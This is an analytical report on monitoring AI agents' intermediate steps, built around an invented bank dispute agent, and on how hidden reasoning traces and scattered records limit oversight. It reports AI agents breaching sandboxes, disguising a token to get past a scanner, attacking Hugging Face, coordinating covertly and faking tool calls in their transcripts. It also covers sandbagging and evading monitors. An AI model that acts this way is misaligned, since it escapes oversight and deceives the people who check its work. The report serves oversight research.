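# Monitoring the steps of AI agents in proprietary systems, and its cost to privacy

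## What is process-level monitoring, and who can see which steps?

Process-level monitoring means checking the intermediate steps of an AI agent's work, either while the agent runs or afterwards from a record. Outcome-level checking judges a run only by its final answer or the state it leaves behind. The difference matters more as agents take on longer jobs, because an agent can break rules along the way and still produce a sound result. But the steps contain people's personal data and companies' secrets. Most commercial agents are also proprietary, meaning that a company controls the model, the instructions or the surrounding software and does not open them to inspection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) classes 23 of the 30 prominent agents it documents as fully closed at the product level. The part of such an agent's run that reaches an overseer is the overseer's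 view. When parts of the run are missing from that view, the overseer has partial observability.

### Agents, trajectories and logs

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines it as a system that plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. Both definitions cover mostly the same systems. Here, "agent" means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings.

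Reid and colleagues also distinguish between an agent's parts. Who owns each part largely determines who can see what. The model is a large language model that produces text. The harness is ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model as new text. A scaffold adds further tools, memory and services.

A trajectory is everything that happens in one run, from the instructions to the final effects, whether or not anyone records it. A log is the part that someone has recorded. Many authors use one word for both, which makes it harder to discuss what a log leaves out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of a trial. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) also calls the agent's own log its trajectory, but explains that this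 log is incomplete because its smallest unit is a single action. If the agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private login keys and uploads them somewhere, the log contains only the command that ran the script, not the files or the destination.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) lists what a complete record would contain: the agent's plans and subgoals, every tool call with its parameters and response, the reasoning behind each action, and the final output with side effects such as database writes. The paper notes that an agent can reach the right answer by making up intermediate data that happens to match the truth, or by using a tool it should not have used. An outcome-level check passes both runs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly distinguishes checking whether a model's output is correct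 from checking whether an agent behaved correctly over time.

The distinction between outcomes and steps also applies to measuring privacy. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) tests how agents handle protected information. Its leak rate counts only disclosures in the agent's final action. Separate trajectory-level measures track the information as it enters the agent's context.

### A bank's dispute agent

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a bank uses a closed model to settle card disputes. The bank is the deployer because it puts the agent to work on its own tasks and data. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The bank's harness reaches the model through an API, a channel over which one company's software sends requests to another's. Each dispute takes about 40 steps.

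Suppose a cardholder disputes a £180 hotel charge, saying she cancelled in time. The harness sends the provider the bank's instructions and her complaint. The model requests her recent transactions, and the harness looks them up in the bank's database and sends them to the provider along with the earlier exchange. The model then requests the hotel's cancellation terms. The exchanges continue until the model requests a refund, the harness posts it and a letter goes out.

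An outcome-level check would compare the refund with the right amount and confirm that it reached her account. The agent's own statement that it paid her would not be enough. In Anthropic's guide, the outcome of a flight booking is whether the reservation exists in the database, not what the agent told the customer. A process-level check would also look at whether the agent checked her identity before paying, opened another customer's file by mistake, or cited a cancellation policy it never retrieved. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund agent that combines the two, checking both that the refund went through and that the log contains an identity check and a refund call within a set limit. At a thousand disputes a day, the bank has a thousand results to check, or 40,000 steps.

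### The layers of a run

A run of the bank's agent has seven layers, held in different places. The system instructions are the standing rules that the bank writes for the agent, plus any that the provider adds. The retrieved records are the cardholder's transactions, her earlier disputes and the bank's file on the hotel. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes as it works towards an answer or action. Some providers return it only in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note, partly to keep rivals from training on it.

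Tool calls are the agent's requests to outside software, which returns its results as text. Messages between agents appear when the bank gives fraud screening to a second agent, or when the hotel has its own agent to answer queries. Reid and colleagues distinguish the bank's case, where one organisation governs every agent and has access to the whole system, from the hotel's, where no organisation has that access.

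Internal activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word, and they exist only on the machines where the model runs. The last layer consists of the effects on outside systems: the credit on the cardholder's account, the letter, and the money reclaimed from the hotel.

### Who sees what

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and examines which parties could supply it. The company that runs the system (the paper's "deployer", closer to what this report calls the provider) can see inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to collect them. A tool provider, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the traffic to its own service. A company that supplies the hardware may be able to infer sensitive facts about users by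 watching the workloads.

For the bank, with ordinary commercial access and no special agreements, the views come out roughly as follows.

| Layer | Provider | Cloud host | Deployer (bank) | End user (cardholder) | Outside evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Yes | Not routinely | Its own, not the provider's | No | Only if a party shares them | On request |
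| Retrieved records | Whatever enters a request | Not routinely | Yes | What the bank shows her | Test data only | On request |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | Not routinely | In full, in summary or not at all | Rarely | As much as any customer | Through the provider |
| Tool calls and results | The text of both | Not routinely | Yes, but not all that a tool does internally | No | In its own tests | On request |
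| Messages between agents | Those that pass through its model | Not routinely | Its own agents' side | No | In its own tests | From each firm separately |
| Internal activations | Yes, if it captures them | Not routinely | No | No | No | No |
| Effects on outside systems | No | No | In its own systems, partly elsewhere | On her own account | In a test copy | Afterwards, from records and complaints |

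The columns for the cloud host and the regulator are the least fixed, because contracts determine what a host may look at and statute determines what a regulator may demand. "Not routinely" also doesn't rule out a host reading the steps, since it controls the machines. Special hardware exists to prevent hosts from reading what runs on them.

Anthropic's account of what it can see has large gaps, even though the provider's column looks the fullest. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and analysed each one separately, because it has no reliable way to join separate requests into a session. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, and it could not see whether a person reviewed the agent's work later. Similarly, the bank's provider receives a refund request for £180 and, a moment later, a line of text reporting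 success, but has no independent evidence that the money moved or that a clerk approved it first. A later request includes the earlier exchange, unless the harness trims the history or splits the case between two agents. The 2024 claim about seeing inputs and outputs therefore holds for the model's inputs and outputs, but not for the whole run.

The provider sees more when it also sells the finished agent. Anthropic can follow a workflow from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Staufer and colleagues describe OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent similarly, since OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding. They add that every company has limited control over what happens with external tools.

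The bank has the opposite problem, because it knows its own systems but cannot look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues found this split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. The platform cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The 30 agents in the index vary widely in how much of their work they show. Ten give detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, six give summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, and twelve offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a rate limit. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025, so business customers may see more than the index records.

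Outside evaluators see what others choose to show them. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Wattamwar and colleagues propose giving evaluators a standard partial view, in which an agent exposes its visible output, its tool calls and some "evaluator-safe" context for auditing. They present this as work in progress, and someone other than the evaluator would still decide what is safe to show.

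The provider and the bank could reconstruct most of the cardholder's case if they pooled what each can see. They would still lack the reasoning of the hotel's agent, which belongs to a third firm and perhaps to a second provider. Each would also have to share the material it has most reason to withhold.

### Worries about surveillance and power

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measure: identifiers that show an action was taken by an agent, real-time monitoring that flags or blocks problems as they occur, and activity logs for later investigation. They argue that real-time monitoring does not require storage. For example, a messaging service can use an automatic filter to delete harmful messages without keeping chat logs. By early 2024, some cloud companies already sold language models on no-logging terms while still monitoring for abuse, although one kept logs for 72 hours. These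 terms were an early form of zero data retention, in which a provider commits, with exceptions, not to store prompts and responses after processing a request.

The paper acknowledges that its own proposals carry dangers. If agents do much of what people used to do themselves, information about the agents is close to being information about the people. It may even be easier to gather, since the activity of many users runs through a few central companies. Governments or companies could use it for unjustified surveillance. Monitoring by hardware suppliers is a further concern in the paper, because a handful of firms dominate that market and watching their customers would come near to watching much of society. A less obvious risk is that power could concentrate if banks and websites accepted only agents from certified companies, since users would have to go to those companies however invasive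 their logging.

Their remedies mostly limit what data is collected and who can see it. Data collection should increase with the risk of the activity. Access should vary in granularity (summary statistics, records without names, or identifiable records) and in quantity (everything, approved searches, or single records when someone shows a need for them), and nobody should get more than a legitimate purpose requires. They also suggest voluntary standards, but concede that these may not deter malicious users or make them visible. They do not call for immediate adoption of any of these measures.

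### Three interests that "privacy" lumps together

An objection to monitoring "on privacy grounds" may refer to any of three interests, each held by a different party. The cardholder has an interest in her personal data, such as where she stayed, what she spent and what she told the bank. Data protection law applies to this data, and Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data when the agent has access to files about identifiable people. The bank has an interest in business confidentiality, which covers its dispute rules, its refund thresholds and the signs it uses to spot fraud. The provider has an interest in its trade secrets, which include its model's weights, its own instructions and, in many providers' view, the reasoning trace. Chan and colleagues discuss the first two interests and say little about the third.

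Contracts already make some of these distinctions. Anthropic let outside research groups use a privacy-preserving tool to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It had the right to review their findings for user privacy and, separately, for its own confidential information, as well as for research accuracy and material that could help people break its usage policies.

A single sentence in a log can involve the interests of the cardholder, the bank and the provider. Suppose the reasoning trace in the hotel case reads, "She has disputed two other hotel bills since her separation, and the bank asks for no evidence below £200 from customers of ten years' standing, so refund without contacting the hotel." Removing her name and the mention of her separation protects the cardholder and leaves the bank's threshold visible. Encrypting the whole trace protects the provider,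 but it also prevents the bank from learning that its agent used a customer's separation to decide a refund. The bank can agree to show its rules to an auditor, but that agreement does not cover the cardholder's personal details or the provider's model. A regulator's promise of secrecy may satisfy both companies and do little for the cardholder if she objects to an official reading the file at all.

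## What does watching the steps catch that checking the result misses?

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) reports a case in which two leading language models, acting as judges, scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher. The agent's tool calls showed that it had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt's test, which is based on those calls, scored the run 0.000.

The test needs no access to the model's reasoning. A person first reviews a machine-readable list of what the agent must check, which records it may use and how recent they may be. Software then compares the agent's searches and retrievals with the list, so the same log always gets the same score. One example asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that answers yes because it found a report dated 12 March fails, even if yes is the right answer. Flynt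 calls a correct answer reached this way "state-invalid correct". The test is strictest about claims that something does not exist. If an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, 70% of the score depends on whether it searched the places where such a review would be, and 30% on the answer.

The bank's agent would fail in the same way if it refunded the hotel charge after concluding that the hotel has no cancellation terms, without having asked for them. Flynt works alone and reports case studies, which cannot establish how often this happens. The test also catches only violations that someone has written down in advance.

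### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Tool calls show what an agent did but often not why, which is the argument for giving its reasoning trace to a monitor. A monitor is software, usually another language model, that reads a run and flags trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking in coding tasks, where an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. They found that reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could do the reading.

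OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) also compares monitors that read the reasoning trace with monitors that see only actions. Davies and Bearman (2026) say the company's later reporting builds on that paper, in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, their audit of what the leading developers publish. They recommend a design in which monitors judge the same kinds of runs with only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. The gap between a monitor that can read the reasoning and one that sees only actions is the uplift, or what the trace adds.

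Measuring the gap requires counting false alarms as well as detections, because a monitor that flags every run misses nothing. Suppose 10 of the bank's 1,000 daily disputes go wrong. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give staff nine real cases and about fifty false alarms to review. If the reasoning trace helped the monitor catch the tenth case but doubled the false alarms, the bank might reasonably prefer to do without the trace.

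OpenAI first reported uplift in a routine release in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document published with the model, and has done so again for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind also reports all three conditions, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena. But Davies and Bearman found that the companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics. The companies' disclosures therefore do not support a single figure for how much the reasoning adds, or a ranking of whose models are easiest to monitor.

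There is also evidence that the gain is uneven. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without the agent's reasoning trace and found that the trace helped when an agent openly stated a hidden side task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. The paper's main experiments still use only actions, because a trace may be missing or untrue.

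*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a monitor correctly identified the answers that a model had changed after a hint from a supposed authority. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the model's reasoning trace had helped.

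Their other experiment gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's reasoning about whether the code was vulnerable, that model's conclusion and the reference answer. For one of the three models under test, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across all three models, humans had marked 34 analyses as incorrect, and the jury marked only four of those as incorrect. An independent expert working from the same material agreed with the original human labels much more closely than the jury did, so the jury had enough information to do better.

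### A model that worked around its limits

Controlled tests cover failures that researchers knew to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes some that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had given a few staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying after it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

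In one evaluation, the model was told to speed up the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub, a public site for code. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then published its work. The work was good, and several later record-breaking entries to the same benchmark cite it, so anyone judging the run by its result would have seen a success.

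In another run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server behind an evaluation. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning trace that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A filter that only checks whether each command is allowed cannot detect where the sequence is heading.

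OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and decides whether the model may continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

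This is encouraging but hard to weigh. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, though it concedes that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Replays are also imperfect, because the model may behave differently the second time and the rebuilt environment may not match the original. The monitor was also one of several changes. For instance, OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and trained them to do better.

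In one example of a low-severity miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command timed out before it ran. The next such command might not time out. If OpenAI graded the miss by the damage done, it was judging a step by its outcome, a habit that step-by-step monitoring should correct.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger failure had already happened by the time that account appeared. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

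Investigators could tell from the damage alone that something had broken in, but they needed the steps to learn how many agents took part and what they wanted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

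The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot break 30 to 40% of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they shared a store of software packages with agents in other sandboxes, and they turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

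Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned them perfect scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts. This mistake led them to start large projects to fool the imagined scorer and to attack Hugging Face, primarily to find clues about how the scorer worked. An investigator who knew only that hackers had taken private data related to the test might well have assumed that they wanted the answers.

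The reasoning traces also give evidence of whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Clearer instructions would help an agent that misunderstands its limits but do little for one that knowingly exceeds them.

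The log of actions was less trustworthy than the reasoning. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls of this kind. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted with excitement in its reasoning that the fake had worked. Bühler and colleagues had warned that an agent's own log can be incomplete, but these agents falsified parts of theirs because they expected somebody to check their steps.

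All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it cannot rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in faking their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR is unsure why they seemed uninterested, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on reasoning traces may have left them unconcerned about who reads the traces.

Reading the steps was expensive and unreliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, so METR had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The reading agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. When one agent used stolen credentials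 to submit malicious code under an innocent label, the reading agent that described this did not make clear that it was deceptive.

OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing that was important to the conclusions.

All this reading took place after the attack. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is a company's estimate of its own safeguard, but it is believable because the reasoning in the transcripts is so candid.

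### Does the trace show what drives the model?

The main objection to relying on reasoning traces is that a model need not reveal its reasoning this openly. A trace is faithful when its content reflects the computation that produced the model's output, and even a fluent, sensible trace may be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe its computation. Or it may encode its reasoning in the text in a form readers cannot see. Each failure needs a different kind of test, and no leading developer reports results for a full set of these tests.

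In the bank example, the agent might write "the hotel's terms allow a refund" in its trace when it had actually based its decision on the cardholder's long record as a customer. A monitor would check the terms, find that they do allow a refund, and pass the run. Models can also sometimes keep a consideration out of the trace entirely.

Researchers worried about losing the trace before they had much evidence that this was happening. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, called monitoring the trace a "new and fragile opportunity". Three months later, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the trace contained everything needed to reach the same output.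 Several frontier models scored highly on both of these early measures. However, the method measures how models reason by default, and the researchers present it as a complement to tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control its reasoning trace and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. With full context, the monitor sees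 everything, including the model's actions, so seeing the actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also found that Astra respects security boundaries better than its predecessor, and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

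The last figure would be more reassuring if the model had been equally easy to read, because a model may draw fewer flags either by behaving better or by revealing less to the monitor. The decline in readability is also not clearly limited to models told to hide. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations show the decrease, and that they include conditions in which nobody interferes with the signals the model gives.

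Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman note, however, that although Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, the scores are improving in its more powerful models.

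### Why an imperfect trace is still worth reading

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) replies that monitoring does not require the trace to be completely faithful. An overseer needs to see what the model used the trace to think about, and dangerous tasks need to force the model to write its reasoning down. The model can still do some private reasoning on harmless tasks. An agent planning a break-in over several days needs notes, much as a person would, and those notes can reveal the plan even if they are self-serving in places, but a model may not need notes to give a single dishonest answer.

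OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Astra. Since it has found no concealed reasoning, it suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But according to the system card, as Davies and Bearman quote it, the set of tasks that Astra can complete without any reasoning trace "is greatly expanded". The *Roadmap*'s reply no longer helps with the tasks that join this set, and no published figure shows how close the set has come to including tasks that would do serious harm.

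A model that can control its trace will not necessarily use that ability to hide something. It would also have to choose to hide it, and still finish its task while doing so. Developers can influence that choice through training. Penalising particular content in the trace puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour, so the trace may reveal less to the developer.

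The reply succeeds, but it supports a narrower use of reasoning traces than some advocates might want. An admission in the trace is good evidence of misconduct, and in the Hugging Face case it was the best evidence of motive available. A trace that shows no misconduct is much weaker evidence of good conduct, and it becomes weaker as models gain control over what they write. Traces are therefore better for flagging possible misconduct than for certifying that an agent behaved well. They are most useful alongside a record of the agent's actions, because one can be misleading when the other is not. The agents in July faked some of their tool calls but wrote about it openly in their reasoning. If a model instead kept misconduct out of its reasoning, some of its actions would still leave evidence on systems it does not control.

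OpenAI has responded to the decline by monitoring more. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all trajectories inside the company in full, including the reasoning, and alerts staff who can stop the work. A parallel system, which the company says takes significant compute, covers all use of Astra with tools by outside customers. The card also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the reasoning trace. These monitors belong to the provider, and the bank, which may receive only a summary of the reasoning, could not run the same check on its own agent. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the hesitations and self-corrections a monitor would need, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

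## Why are many steps of a proprietary agent out of an overseer's reach?

The bank receives at most a summary of its agent's reasoning because the provider chooses to send no more. Other steps are out of reach because different companies hold parts of the record, reading all of it takes money and attention, and some of the model's reasoning never becomes text. The causes matter because the remedies differ. A provider can change its policy and a bank can hire reviewers, but neither can recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

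### Reasoning that only the provider can read

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning traces since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its work. He complained that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt was a big step backwards for developers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also cites safety as the reason that users of two later models, o3 and o4-mini, see only summaries.

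Anthropic at first returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but switched to summaries with Claude 4. Its 2025 developer guide, *Extended thinking*, directed customers to the sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full text. According to the current guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and newer models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request, as does Google, according to *Gemini thinking*. All three companies charge customers for the full reasoning even though it is hidden.

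An agent still needs its earlier reasoning after each tool call, so the providers send it out in encrypted form. In the hotel case, the model returns a request for the hotel's cancellation terms and an encrypted block containing the reasoning behind the request. The bank's harness fetches the terms and sends them back with the block unchanged. The provider then decrypts the block so the model can continue. OpenAI does this when a customer does not let it store responses. Otherwise it can keep the reasoning itself, and the harness refers to it by an identifier. Under zero data retention, the bank may therefore hold the only lasting copy of its agent's reasoning without being able to read it.

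The providers also restrict what a customer can do with these blocks. If the bank's harness rewrites an earlier tool result, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models lose the reasoning that came after it, and Anthropic's newest models may reject the request. OpenAI lists this loss among its safeguards against copying. But the bank might have a good reason to rewrite a result, such as blanking out the cardholder's name once the agent no longer needs it.

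Reasoning summaries are an unreliable substitute. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent acknowledged that o3 sometimes omitted the summary, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests do. The respondent added that OpenAI had improved this for GPT-5.

The bank also cannot simply ask the agent for its reasons, because Anthropic warns that several newer models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. Some of these models write short progress notes between tool calls, and the bank can display summaries of the notes while the reasoning stays hidden. A note such as "terms retrieved, refund due" would help a clerk follow the case, but the model writes these notes for an audience and can skip them.

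### How strong is the case for secrecy?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can do it without permission. A reasoning trace is especially useful for this because it shows how the stronger model reached its answer. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises an experiment from a report OpenAI published that November. OpenAI trained "student" models on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from summaries, so withholding the trace does protect something valuable.

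There is also published evidence that rivals try to obtain a model's reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write out that reasoning step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

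Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports another campaign, active from early July 2026. Its operators manipulated the models into outputting protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

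These accounts come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check the data behind them. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

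Much of the alleged copying also did not depend on traces. Anthropic attributes about 13 million of the exchanges it counted to MiniMax, and lists MiniMax's targets as coding and tool use, which ordinary outputs reveal. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting traces to more elaborate methods, but the July campaign suggests that traces are still useful to copiers.

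The defences seem to work against direct attempts. On an internal OpenAI test, attacks that tried to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. However, the defences block overseers as well as copiers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

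I think this is a fair objection, because copying and oversight need very different quantities of text.

 

Anthropic describes a huge volume of repetitive prompts as the mark of someone copying a model. The bank's auditors might want the traces of only fifty suspicious runs a day, which a provider could release to a vetted customer without giving a rival much to train on. Vetting would be difficult, though. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying with ordinary customers' requests. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers also buy conversation logs from legitimate accounts, so a provider would have to control what customers did with the traces. Despite these risks, withholding the traces is a commercial choice, and Anthropic chose to release them with Sonnet 3.7.

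### Records scattered across companies

Even if the bank had every trace, it could not see what happens inside other companies' systems. Suppose the hotel offers its terms through a remote server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI treats such servers as third-party services, so their operators' retention policies apply to whatever the agent sends them.

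The records also expire at different times. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions. If the agent does its calculations in a container, a temporary workspace on OpenAI's machines, the files are lost when it expires. If the cardholder complains six weeks later that she received £80 instead of £180, the bank may be the only party that still has a record of the run, and that record won't show why the hotel's server returned the terms it did.

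Delegation makes the record even harder to follow. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading long runs, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, and tries it on a run in which an agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the run's nearly 13 million tokens. The evaluators had all the logs. If other firms had run the sub-agents, the lead agent's own log would have contained only about 11% of the tokens. Its instructions to the sub-agents would not fill the gap, because a sub-agent may not do what the lead agent asked, as the researchers caution.

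The provider, in turn, sees only the text that the harness sends back from the bank's machines. Most of these gaps come from the terms of contracts. The bank could require its regular suppliers to keep records for a year and to mark them with a shared case number. That would not help with a website the agent found a minute ago, because its owner has no agreement with the bank.

### What it would cost to read everything

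The bank's agent takes 40,000 steps a day, or 14.6 million a year. The table below shows what reviewing them might cost. It assumes a person needs 30 seconds per step and costs £25 an hour, each step adds 1,500 tokens of new text, and a monitoring model costs £2 per million tokens read. The last row uses the monitor imagined earlier, which flags about 59 of the 1,000 daily disputes, nine of them correctly.

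| Method | Work per day | Cost per day | Cost per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every step | 333 hours | £8,330 | £8.33 |
| A model reads each finished run once | 60 million tokens | £120 | £0.12 |
| A model rereads the run so far after every step | 1.23 billion tokens | £2,460 | £2.46 |
| A model reads each run once and people read the flagged runs | 60 million tokens and 20 hours | £610 | £0.61 |

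Rereading is expensive because each new step adds to the text the monitor has to read again. Over 40 steps, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps' worth of text instead of 40, which is 20.5 times as much. For a run of *n* steps the multiple is (*n* + 1)/2, so a run of 554 steps would cost about 277 times as much to reread as to read once. Caching the repeated text would reduce the bill. Longer steps also cost more to read. OpenAI says the reasoning in a single response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At 20,000 tokens a step, reading each step only once would still cost the bank £1,600 a day.

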